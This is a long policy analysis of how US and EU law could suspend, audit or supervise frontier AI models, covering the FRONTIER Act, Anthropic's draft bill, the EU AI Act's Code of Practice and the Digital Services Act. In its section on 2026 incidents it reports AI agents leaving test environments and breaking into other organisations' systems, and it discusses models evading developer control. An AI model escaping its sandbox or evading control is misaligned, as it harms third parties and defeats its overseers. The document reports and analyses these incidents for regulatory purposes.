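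The GPT-5.6 launch meets the test of approval before release, since officials could delay it by not acting. OpenAI waited 12 days for the reported green light. It may have been legally free to go ahead without it, but evidently thought that unwise. "Licensing in fact" fairly describes what happened in June and early July. It's less clear whether the term still applies, because the evidence covers two companies over a few weeks and nobody outside the framework knows how officials have handled later releases.

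The arrangement's gaps are easier to establish. On 3 August, five Democratic senators sent the administration a letter with nine questions (U.S. Senate, 2026). They asked what standard a model must fail before the government restricts it, which officials decide and under what law. They also asked whether companies would get notice, a chance to submit technical evidence, deadlines and an appeal. A statutory licensing regime would normally settle these matters in advance; when the FDA rejects a drug, for example, the company at least knows who decided and why.

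The senators also asked how officials would tell an isolated bypass from an unacceptable capability, and how they would treat companies with similar models alike. Anthropic said other public models could find the same flaws. If that is true, Commerce either had better evidence than it shared or singled out one company.

The letter also argues that unpredictable restrictions push customers towards Chinese models. Its evidence is that one Chinese lab's share price roughly doubled after the June shutdown, which shows what investors expected but doesn't establish that customers switched. The concern is still plausible, because a bank that depends on Company A would want a second supplier if Washington could remove the first one overnight.

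Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result the worst version of licensing, because it is arbitrary and comes after release. It is right at least about the timing. If officials had tested Fable 5 against a published standard before launch and found the bypass, a delay would have disrupted customers much less than a shutdown. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* is more hopeful, because any mandatory system would need a government test that can detect when a model crosses a dangerous threshold. But companies can't get much guidance from a secret test.

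### The Commerce Secretary's power under the FRONTIER Act

The June discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act included no way to stop a model. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet* noted that after a bad audit, "the release ships anyway". Section 8 of the July bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if the Secretary found an "imminent catastrophic risk".

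A catastrophic risk, in the U.S. House of Representatives text, involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must contribute in one of three ways:

- It gives help that isn't publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
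- It evades the control of its developer or user.

An order can be partial. For example, the Secretary could forbid Company A to offer its model without a particular cyberattack filter, so the pharmacy's assistant could keep running with the filter on. This is better than the June directive, which targeted foreigners but affected everyone. But a partial order helps only if the provider can carry it out quickly, so a supervisor should ask providers in advance which customers and functions they can switch off separately.

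The Secretary could first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, unless the Secretary explained in writing why there was no time. The order would last no more than 45 days, and the developer could ask for a hearing within the first ten. At the hearing, the department would have to hand over the information it relied on and show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. However, the Secretary would decide the outcome and could choose the officer who conducts the hearing.

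A final order needs a full written finding. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it repeatedly, with a new finding each time. Once the order is final, the developer can sue, but only in the federal trial court in Washington, which can set the order aside if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. Judges applying that standard usually give officials considerable latitude. The order stays in force during the lawsuit unless the court decides otherwise.

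Defying an order would cost up to $10 million per violation, and each day would count as a separate violation. Company A's revenue averages about $11 million a day, so the maximum penalty would take almost all the revenue it earned by staying online. Anyone who wilfully broke an order could also go to prison for up to ten years.

Under the bill, no court could review a provisional order until the Secretary issued a final one, except to hear a claim that the scheme itself is unconstitutional. A Secretary who let a provisional order lapse would therefore never have to defend it in court. A shutdown as short as the June controls, which lasted 18 days, could escape review this way. The public might not see the order either, because the department would only have to publish final orders, though Congress would receive a copy within three days.

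Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. This might not prevent a repeat of the 12 June action, because Commerce's letter to Anthropic cited military-intelligence uses and emerging technology. A later Secretary could cite the same grounds and argue that section 8 didn't apply. Anthropic could sue and argue that catastrophic risk was the real ground. It would be simpler to bar the use of export controls against access to a released model unless the Secretary follows section 8.

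### A judge's decision under Anthropic's draft

Anthropic's draft AEGIS Act uses the same thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, but Commerce would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model. As reported, the draft covers only risks from biological weapons, cyberattacks or a model escaping its developer's control, not from chemical or nuclear weapons. An outside evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it. CNA reported that no other department or official could suspend a model, and press accounts mention no exception for other legal grounds. If the text matches these reports, it would block export controls like those in June more reliably than the FRONTIER Act would.

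Anthropic's draft bill also covers fewer companies than the FRONTIER Act. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the policy framework behind the draft applies to developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act applies to any company above the compute threshold, including small ones.

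Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic, which was itself just subject to a suspension, has an obvious interest in making suspension harder. But the case for involving a judge doesn't depend on the company's motives. On 27 August a federal court in California ruled that the Pentagon had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic by labelling it a "supply chain risk", according to Faegre Drinker (2026). The company had insisted on limits to the military use of its models. Officials who would misuse that label might also misuse an emergency order, and 45 days offline could do lasting damage before any court reviewed the order.

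Free-speech law also supports involving a judge. In Freedman v. Maryland (1965), the Supreme Court allowed a state to review films before their release only if the censor went to court promptly and carried the burden of proof. Courts haven't settled how far that protection covers what an AI model writes. If it applies, Anthropic's draft would be much easier to defend than the FRONTIER Act.

### Company A under each proposal

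Suppose an outside evaluator finds that Company A's main model can help a novice write software that would disable a city's water treatment. Day 0 is the day the evaluator's report reaches the Commerce Department. Press accounts of Anthropic's draft give no deadlines for the department or the judge, so the table uses an assumed three days for each.

| Day | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
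| −3 | The evaluator finishes its test | The evaluator finishes its test |
| 0 | The Secretary issues a provisional order without notice, and Company A shuts the model off | Commerce starts preparing its case, and the model stays available |
| 3 | Congress must have a copy of the order | Commerce asks the judge for a suspension (assumed) |
| 6 | The model is still off | The judge agrees, and Company A shuts the model off (assumed) |
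| 10 | Company A asks for a hearing, on the last day allowed | — |
| 40 | The Secretary must have ruled on Company A's objections | — |
| 41 | The Secretary issues a final order, and Company A sues | — |
| 51 | The court must have set a timetable for the case | — |
| 131 | The final order lapses unless the Secretary has renewed it | — |

Company A could speed this up by asking for a hearing on day 1. The Secretary would then have to rule by day 31, and the provisional order would lapse by day 38 unless a final order had replaced it.

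The FRONTIER Act could keep the model offline for 45 days without a judge reviewing the case, even if the evaluator was wrong. That would cost Company A up to about $490 million in revenue, and section 8 provides no compensation. Under Anthropic's draft, the model would stay available for another six days on these assumptions, even if the evaluator was right. Company A would probably fix the problem itself in that time, but the power is meant for companies that wouldn't. A judge might also act sooner, since federal courts can issue temporary restraining orders within a day in ordinary cases.

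Combining the two looks better than using either alone. The Secretary could suspend a model immediately for, say, ten days, but would need a judge's approval to extend the suspension. Under that rule, the June controls would have reached a court by 22 June, and the water utility would still have been protected from day 0.

### Whether the powers come too late

Both proposals allow suspension only when there is a threat of catastrophe, and critics consider that threshold too high. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face caused far less than $1 billion in damage. According to Baker Botts, so did every other incident that the leading labs have disclosed. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* notes that such incidents have nonetheless intensified the debate over where to set the limits.

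Both texts are about risk, so past damage isn't decisive. A break-in that did little harm could still prove that a model can cause a disaster. Defenders can also reply that suspension is meant for emergencies, and that audits and fines exist for lesser failings. A high threshold for suspension also protects against abuse. On Anthropic's description, the June bypass would have fallen far below that threshold.

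The FRONTIER Act's standard of "imminent catastrophic risk" may be easier to meet than it looks. The bill defines the term as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is only a "foreseeable and material risk" of a disaster. Read literally, the risk has to exist now, but the disaster could be years away. A Secretary could claim that almost any leading model that is good at cyberattacks poses such a risk. A court might rely on the ordinary meaning of "imminent" and require more. Congress could avoid this dispute by stating how likely the disaster must be, and over what period.

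Neither proposal would do much about a model whose weights are already public. An order under section 8 binds only the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acts together with them, so it doesn't cover unconnected people who have already downloaded the weights.

A supervisor would also have few options between publishing a report and shutting a model down. If it learned that Company A's safeguards were getting weaker but saw no catastrophe coming, it could not order a repair under section 8. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission require one. An American law could add a similar power, with a deadline for the fix and a normal right of appeal, and keep the emergency order for companies that ignore a repair order or for dangers that can't wait.

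## Supervising large-scale risks from models: the EU AI Act

The European Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test a model, order providers to fix it, request its withdrawal and impose fines. It cannot delay a model's release, because the Act does not require approval beforehand. Each provider decides how much risk is acceptable, explains the decision to the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises models) and is accountable for it afterwards.

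### Two sets of duties

Article 53 of the Act applies to all general-purpose models. Company A has to document how it built and tested its model, give the pharmacy and other downstream businesses the information they need, adopt a policy for obeying EU copyright law, and publish a summary of its training data. The policy must respect opt-outs, which are notices from publishers forbidding others to mine their sites for data. The Commission's template for the summary includes a list of the top 10% of scraped web domains, ranked by amount of content, so a large newspaper can check whether its site is among them. Free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless they carry systemic risk, but their providers must still adopt the copyright policy and publish the summary.

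Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from attack. The provider of a distilled model that stayed under the threshold would have only the Article 53 duties unless the Commission designated the model as having systemic risk.

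The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. A supervisor therefore needs to know when a model was launched before accusing its provider of a breach.

Article 55 leaves open how thorough an evaluation must be and how much risk is acceptable. Most of the detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency and copyright for all providers, and a chapter on safety and security for providers of models with systemic risk.

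### Company A under the Code

Suppose Company A has signed the Code and is about to train its main model. It must finalise a Safety and Security Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that the model will pass the threshold, and give the framework to the AI Office within five business days of finalising it. The framework describes how the company will assess and reduce risks, who is responsible, and when it will run quick tests during training, for instance each time the total computing used doubles.

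The company then identifies the risks. The Code requires every signatory to examine four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Company A must also look for others, such as threats to public health or fundamental rights. It writes scenarios for each risk, including one in which a user with little training attacks a water utility.

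Next come the acceptance criteria, which determine whether the company goes ahead. For the four named risks, the Code requires measurable levels of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. Company A could base its levels on the trial from the approval example, in which novices plan a mock attack with or without the model:

| Level | Increase in novices' success rate with the model | What Company A does |
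|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 10 percentage points | Releases the model with ordinary monitoring |
| 2 | 10 to 25 points | Releases it only with safeguards that bring the increase under 10 |
| 3 | Over 25 points | Holds it back until stronger safeguards exist |

Without safeguards, the model raises the success rate by 14 points, which puts it at level 2. After Company A trains it to refuse requests about attacking industrial equipment and adds a filter, the increase falls to 4 points. The Code also requires a safety margin, since tests can miss some of a model's abilities. If the result could be wrong by 5 points, an increase of 4 would still be acceptable, but an increase of 7 would not.

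Testers must try as hard to draw out dangerous abilities as a likely attacker would. Qualified outside evaluators must also test the model, unless Company A can't find any evaluators or can show that the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process. The company must also protect the model's weights from outside criminals and its own staff.

If Company A judges a risk unacceptable, it has committed not to proceed. Otherwise it can launch. It must send the AI Office a Model Report by launch day, with the test results, the safeguards, the outside evaluators' findings and its reasons for going ahead. The full report can arrive up to 15 business days late if the company sends an interim version on time. The AI Office might not have read either version before the model reaches the assistant's 60 million EU users.

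Company A must update the report when a change undermines the report's reasoning, and generally at least every six months for its most capable models. Extra training that makes the model better at cyberattacks would require it to update the report. The change that made the model worse at converting units probably wouldn't, because the resulting errors at the pharmacy, the bank and the haulier have little to do with the four named risks.

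Serious incidents have their own deadlines, counted from when the provider learns that its model was involved:

| Result of the incident | First report due |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

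The provider sends an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then a final report within 60 days. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that these reports go to the AI Office and national authorities, not to the public. If a wrong dose killed the child, Company A would have ten days to report it, but it might learn of the death late because the father would probably complain to the pharmacy.

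### Who signed the Code

*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign.

Meta has the same legal duties as the signatories, but it has to show that its own methods are adequate, whereas a signatory can point to the Code as evidence that it complies with the Act. The Commission can also take a signatory's commitments into account when it sets a fine. It can't fine a signatory merely for departing from the Code, because only the Act is binding. However, a signatory that ignores its commitments loses the benefit of having signed.

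### What the Commission can do

The AI Office prefers to start with informal talks. In its guidance on the new powers, the European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" a first tool of choice and reserves the formal powers for cases that talks don't resolve.

The Commission's mildest formal step is a request for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of possible fines. The Commission can fine a company for refusing to answer, or for giving an incomplete or misleading answer, without having to show that the model is dangerous.

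If the documents are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also act after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The provider must give access, but another government may obstruct this. It took the EU months to test Anthropic's Mythos after the American export controls, and an EU official admitted that this could happen again, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*

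Third, the Commission can require corrective measures. If an evaluation raised serious and substantiated concern about Company A's cyberattack filter, the Commission could require the company to strengthen it. The company could instead offer its own fix, and the Commission could make that fix binding and close the case.

In more serious cases, the Commission can request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer quoted by MLex (2026), says the AI Office can't restrict models and that its strongest power is to impose fines. That contradicts the Commission's guidance, but he is partly right, because the Act's penalty for ignoring such a request is a fine and the Commission can't switch off a provider's servers itself.

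Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Company A, the maximum would be $120 million, or about 11 days' revenue. A company that defied a suspension under the FRONTIER Act could owe that much after 12 days. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must hear the company's response, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

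### The 2026 incidents

The first test came almost immediately, in July 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had left their test environments and entered other organisations' systems. The systems belonged to Hugging Face in OpenAI's case and to three organisations in Anthropic's. Google reported a similar incident in September, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026).

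*EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (The Indian Express) cites officials who said both companies had informed the Commission before disclosing the incidents publicly. In late August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. It asked leading providers about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor models after release. It sent a second set of requests to more than 30 companies that had not published training-data summaries.

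The Commission's inquiry into the incidents became public in October, when Euronews published *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The scientific panel held a special meeting on loss of control on 9 October, according to the European Commission's page on the panel.

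By 9 November the companies had answered the first requests, and the AI Office was analysing the replies. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told reporters in Lisbon that the Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions on 6 November, asking how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents took place in Europe. She admitted that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and lacked an overall picture, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

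On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, though the decision could be delayed until January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

OpenAI's reporting record shows why Virkkunen lacked an overall picture. The company filed a report about agents that had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring, but the Commission wouldn't say when it received the report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. OpenAI filed no formal report about another incident, which involved the software-sharing site RubyGems. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a provider has to report it. For example, a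 wiki full of agents' messages doesn't clearly fit any item on the Code's list.

Four months after its powers took effect, the Commission had sent only questions. The European procedure is slower than Washington's was in June, but a company knows which law it may have broken and can respond before any penalty.

### Whether the Act covers testing

The inquiry may depend on Article 2(8), which exempts "research, testing or development activity" on a model before the provider places it on the market or puts it into service. The exemption doesn't cover tests of a model already on sale. The dispute is about unreleased models, like those in the Hugging Face case.

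Read literally, the exemption covers them. Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the breach probably fell outside the reporting duty, which he reads as applying only to models on the market. The Act's definition of a provider gives this reading some support, because it depends on putting the model on the market. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels quoted by Soares, describes the Act as product legislation and sees no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply before release. Four members of the European Parliament also think the current rules exclude testing, but consider this a gap that leaves Europeans unprotected.

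The Commission disagrees, but its explanations don't fully match. It told Soares that providers' duties apply from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. It told MLex that internal use might count as placing a model on the market. An official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said, more narrowly, that the rules don't apply during testing but do once a model gets out and affects the EU market.

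The Act gives the Commission some grounds for supervising unreleased models. The duty to notify can apply before training starts, so the exemption can't cover every unreleased model. A recital also suggests that a model used only internally can count as being on the market if that use is essential to a product for others or affects people's rights. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, argues that the Act can apply once a company deploys a system internally. That argument is fairly strong if Company A uses an unreleased model to run its assistant's security, but weaker if its staff are only testing the model.

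Article 2(8) doesn't exempt "testing in real world conditions", but it would be hard to describe an accidental escape that way. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial outside the laboratory to gather data and check that a system complies with the law.

The Commission's overall position seems sensible, since an exemption meant to protect research has little reason to cover damage to a stranger's computers, but it is uncertain whether a court would accept it. The Commission might have a safer case if it focused on the companies' preparations. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. OpenAI and Anthropic also sell models with systemic risk, so the Commission could examine whether the frameworks they wrote under the Code were adequate.

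Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green MEP who helped negotiate the Act, says that deciding each case separately is "not enough for legal certainty". In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) considers the Hugging Face incident reportable but warns that future incidents may not be. A new law could avoid the problem by requiring a report whenever a provider's model enters or damages someone else's system, whether or not the model is on sale. Küsters points out that aviation investigators already examine accidents on test flights as well as commercial flights.

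### Too weak or too burdensome

The Commission reads the AI Act's duties as beginning with training, so they would cover incidents like the summer's, which a licence required at release would not. The Act offers less protection against a provider that finishes testing, misjudges the danger and launches the model.

Letting providers set their own criteria makes that more likely. Company A chose 10 and 25 points as its limits. A competitor could choose 20 and 50, release a model that Company A would hold back, and still follow the Code if it could justify its choice. Defenders can reply that an official limit would also be partly arbitrary, because nobody knows the right one. But the AI Office receives every signatory's framework, so it could publish the range of limits for each risk without naming companies, and require those with the loosest limits to explain their choices.

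Critics also object that the AI Office depends on companies to report their own failures. Benton (2026) reported that after the wiki incident, members of the European Parliament urged the Office to use its new powers instead. The Office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and downstream businesses, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. These channels could have helped with the wiki, which outside researchers discovered, but they are less useful when only a company's own logs record an incident.

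Other critics accept the law but doubt that the Commission will enforce it. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigned for early use of the powers, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably shape enforcement for years. Brando Benifei, Parliament's lead negotiator on the Act, wants the AI Office to have more staff and political backing. The Commission calls its rules "fully fit for purpose", but an EU official admitted that the bloc might hesitate to use its full powers against American companies because Europe depends on their technology. President Trump has threatened retaliation over EU fines on American firms. The prospect of such hesitation is a serious weakness, because companies have less reason to correct their own mistakes if they expect the Commission to back down.

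Companies have the opposite complaint. Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Google signed, but warned that the rules could slow down product approvals and expose trade secrets. OpenAI also signed, and wants the EU's approach to remain pragmatic and proportionate.

The complaint about trade secrets has some merit, because the AI Office will hold detailed reports on nearly every leading model and will be an obvious target for spies. EU law requires officials to keep the reports confidential, but that won't prevent hacking. The complaint about delay is weaker, since a company can launch without waiting for the AI Office to read its report. Even if compliance cost Company A $20 million a year, that would be only 0.5% of its revenue, whereas a start-up with revenue of $20 million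 couldn't afford it.

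## Supervising a mass-use service: ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission decided that the strictest duties in the Digital Services Act (DSA) apply to ChatGPT. These duties depend on how many people use a service, unlike the AI Act's strictest duties, which depend on what a model can do. From around the turn of the year, OpenAI must assess the harm that ChatGPT could cause across the EU, reduce it and pay an outside firm to check its work.

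### Why the strictest duties follow reach

The DSA has four tiers, and each adds duties to the one below. Every online intermediary, even one that only carries traffic, must publish clear terms of use. Hosts must also let people report illegal content. Online platforms, which are hosts that spread users' content to the public, must handle complaints about their decisions and protect minors. The top tier consists of platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. Only these services must assess systemic risks, according to the European Board for Digital Services (2026).

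Reach matters because even a rare flaw in a widely used service can hurt many people. If an assistant seriously harmed one user in 100,000 each month, Company A would harm 600 of its 60 million EU users, while a start-up with 200,000 users would harm two. The threshold also spares smaller firms high compliance costs. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) cites estimates from $150 million to €260 million a year for a single large platform. Even the lower figure, from the research arm of a technology trade association, is nearly 4% of Company A's revenue.

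But user numbers don't measure the danger to each user. A companion app with 2 million lonely teenagers could do more damage than a search engine with 50 million users, yet it would stay out of the top tier.

### How a chatbot became a search engine

Under the DSA, a search engine lets people search "in principle, all websites" and returns results in any format. The Commission reasoned that ChatGPT is "a hybrid service that qualifies as an online search engine" because it responds to prompts partly by searching the web (quoted in Business Standard, *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*). The AI Act supports this reading. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) cites a recital that describes as a possible search engine a chatbot that searches the web and combines the results.

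OpenAI reported 120.4 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function for the six months to September 2025. The Commission took about ten more months to designate ChatGPT, and by then the reported figure was 159.1 million. That put ChatGPT between the two search engines already in the top tier, Microsoft's Bing (119 million) and Google Search (364 million), according to Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*. These figures are the companies' own, and the Commission has not endorsed their methods. OpenAI has four months from notification to comply. Rijo puts the deadline at the end of December, while the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives it as "by January 2027".

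The label affects OpenAI's duties. The DSA's article on minors, which includes a ban on showing them advertising based on profiling, applies to online platforms and doesn't mention search engines. This could soon matter. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that a few weeks before the designation, OpenAI announced it would bring advertising to ChatGPT across Europe. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that ChatGPT is partly a platform too, because paying users can publish customised versions of it for any registered user to find. If the Commission disagrees, ChatGPT's younger users will have to rely on the general duty to assess and reduce risks.

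### The yearly cycle

If the Commission also designates Company A's assistant, the company must complete its first risk assessment within four months. It must repeat the assessment every year and before launching a risky function, such as memory that carries over between conversations. It must then take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks it finds, and consider whether those measures restrict free expression.

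Every year, an independent auditor chosen and paid by Company A examines whether the company has met each duty. Under the audit rules that Eurlexa reproduces, the auditor's conclusion can be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". A positive conclusion requires a high but not absolute level of assurance. If the auditor recommends changes, the company has a month to report what it has done about them.

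Company A sends the assessments and audits to the Commission and to the regulator in its EU home country, and publishes versions of them. The first 19 services assessed their risks in 2023 but didn't publish the results and audits until late 2024. On that timetable, the public might not see OpenAI's first assessment until spring 2028.

Researchers vetted by a national regulator can request internal data to study systemic risks. Others may use the service's publicly accessible data, but this is less useful for studying an assistant, whose conversations are private, than a social network, where posts are public. The company must also keep a public archive of its advertisements.

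Fines can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover. For Company A that would be $240 million, twice the AI Act's maximum for providers of general-purpose models. If the higher compliance estimate is right, complying for a year would cost more than the largest possible fine. The Commission can also impose repeated penalties on a company that ignores its decision, which makes defiance less attractive.

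### Assessing harm to minors in long conversations

The European Board for Digital Services reports concerns about the effect of AI chatbots on minors' mental well-being. Long conversations are a particular worry, because safeguards that work in the first few messages may weaken after a hundred. A teenager may also come to rely on an assistant over weeks, which would not be apparent from any single answer.

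Suppose that 5% of Company A's EU users, or 3 million people, are under 18, and that 1% of these minors, or 30,000, discuss self-harm in a very long conversation each month. Suppose also that the assistant gives a dangerous answer in 0.5% of short test conversations about self-harm, but in 4% of very long ones. An assessment based on the short tests would predict 150 dangerous conversations a month, when there would be 1,200.

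Existing assessments often leave out this kind of detail. ECNL's *Five Critical Lessons from Three Years of DSA Risk Assessments* (2026), from a civil society group in The Hague, reviewed three rounds of reports on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. TikTok rated its remaining risk to fundamental rights as "medium" without explaining how it reached that rating. It also offered the number of posts it had removed proactively as evidence that its safeguards worked, although that number doesn't show how much illegal content it missed. An assessment of Company A's assistant could fail in similar ways:

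| Subject | Poor assessment | Good assessment | Auditor's check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minors exposed | States the minimum age | Estimates how many minors use the assistant, including those who gave a false age | Tries the age check on people of known age |
| Long conversations | Gives one average safety score | Gives failure rates after 10, 50 and 100 messages, by language | Reruns a sample of long conversations |
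| Effects over time | Counts blocked answers | Follows volunteers' use and well-being for several months | Recalculates the results from the raw data |
| Safeguards | Calls them "robust" | Compares failures with and without each safeguard, and counts distressed teenagers wrongly turned away | Repeats the comparison on a test copy |
| Acceptable risk | Rates the risk "medium" | Sets a numerical limit before testing | Checks that the limit is older than the results |

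A sample of 1,000 simulated long conversations would be enough for the auditor to distinguish a 4% failure rate from a 0.5% rate, since it should find about 40 failures in the first case and about five in the second. Adults could play the teenagers to avoid exposing children to the test. The auditor should still read some real conversations with names removed, since adults may not write as distressed children do.

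### The record since 2023

The European Commission designated the first 19 services in April 2023, and the total is now 28. By 3 December 2026 it had opened more than a dozen proceedings and issued 20 preliminary findings of a breach, according to inSüdthüringen's *EU-Strafe droht*. It has fined three companies a total of €870 million. The dates below come from the Commission's register of designated services.

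| Company | Proceedings opened | Fine imposed | Time taken | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | December 2023 | December 2025 | 24 months | €120 million |
| Temu | October 2024 | May 2026 | 19 months | €200 million |
| AliExpress | March 2024 | July 2026 | 28 months | €550 million |

Critics call the Commission hesitant. It replies that its decisions must survive in court and that it wants better services, not fines for their own sake. Its 30 November settlement with Meta partly supports that reply. Facebook and Instagram users will be able to report illegal content in two clicks instead of 11 to 20, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content*. This is a real improvement, but the settlement came 31 months after the Commission opened the case.

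The Commission got its fastest result with TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded people for watching videos. TikTok had launched the reward programme in France and Spain without first assessing its risks. On 22 April 2024 the Commission opened proceedings and threatened to order a temporary halt. TikTok suspended the rewards two days later, and by August it had made a binding promise to withdraw them from the EU. The Commission can therefore quickly enforce the duty to assess a risky function before launch if it is willing to use interim measures.

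The AliExpress case shows that a bad assessment can itself lead to a fine. The company had not properly evaluated whether it had enough staff to check for illegal products and had overstated how well its detection system worked (Jahangir, 2026, *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine*). It had also neglected how its recommendations and advertising could promote illegal goods.

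However, repeating an assessment every year doesn't guarantee progress. According to Help Net Security's *Meta risks hefty EU fine over millions of scam ads* (2026), the Commission preliminarily found on 3 December that Meta had named scam advertising as a risk in each of its first four assessments, while the risk stayed largely the same. Meta rejects the finding and says it removed more than 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. Like TikTok's figure, this doesn't show how many remained.

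Outside studies mostly criticize the assessments. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* found that the first round largely neglected the role of design and was vague about data and methods. ECNL found that later reports were easier to read but no more informative. It also notes that TikTok reinstated about 43% of the posts whose removal users appealed, while claiming that its automated moderation was over 98% accurate. Both figures could be true, since people are more likely to appeal mistakes, but ECNL is right that TikTok should have explained the difference.

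Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act's First Risk Assessments* considers the audits more useful on average than the risk assessments, and reports that every company except Wikipedia's operator received a negative overall verdict. A single failed check leads to a negative verdict, even if the company passes all the others. KPMG (2026), itself an audit firm, reports that negative opinions fell from 11% in the first year to 6% in the second.

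That fall may reflect better compliance or more lenient auditors. X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, was unusually critical, and X replaced it, according to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025). The DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* points out that auditors have also had to use benchmarks the platforms defined themselves. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) examined audits of 19 services and found significant problems in how auditors verified the companies' transparency data. The European Board for Digital Services could help by publishing better benchmarks, but its second yearly report still doesn't recommend any practices.

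This record suggests that the DSA is better at correcting lasting features of a service, such as a reporting button, than at correcting a particular model. Cases have taken 19 to 28 months, and OpenAI might replace the model behind ChatGPT several times in that period. The Commission should therefore focus on how OpenAI tests long conversations and protects minors, since those practices can outlast any one model. The Commission also has little experience with search engines. As of 24 July, it had sent requests for information to Google Search and Bing but had opened no proceedings against either.

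### Answers given without a web search

If the Digital Services Act covers only ChatGPT answers that use web search, some of the most sensitive conversations fall outside it. For example, a teenager who tells ChatGPT about a bad day may never trigger a search.

Lorente and Gardhouse want the law to cover answers from the model's training, arguing that they serve the same purpose as search results. They cite a figure that ChatGPT searches the web for 46% of queries. The purposes are similar, but the DSA's definition of a search engine refers to searching websites, and its definition of a search engine's users refers to "indexed" information. A model's weights are neither a set of websites nor an index in the ordinary sense.

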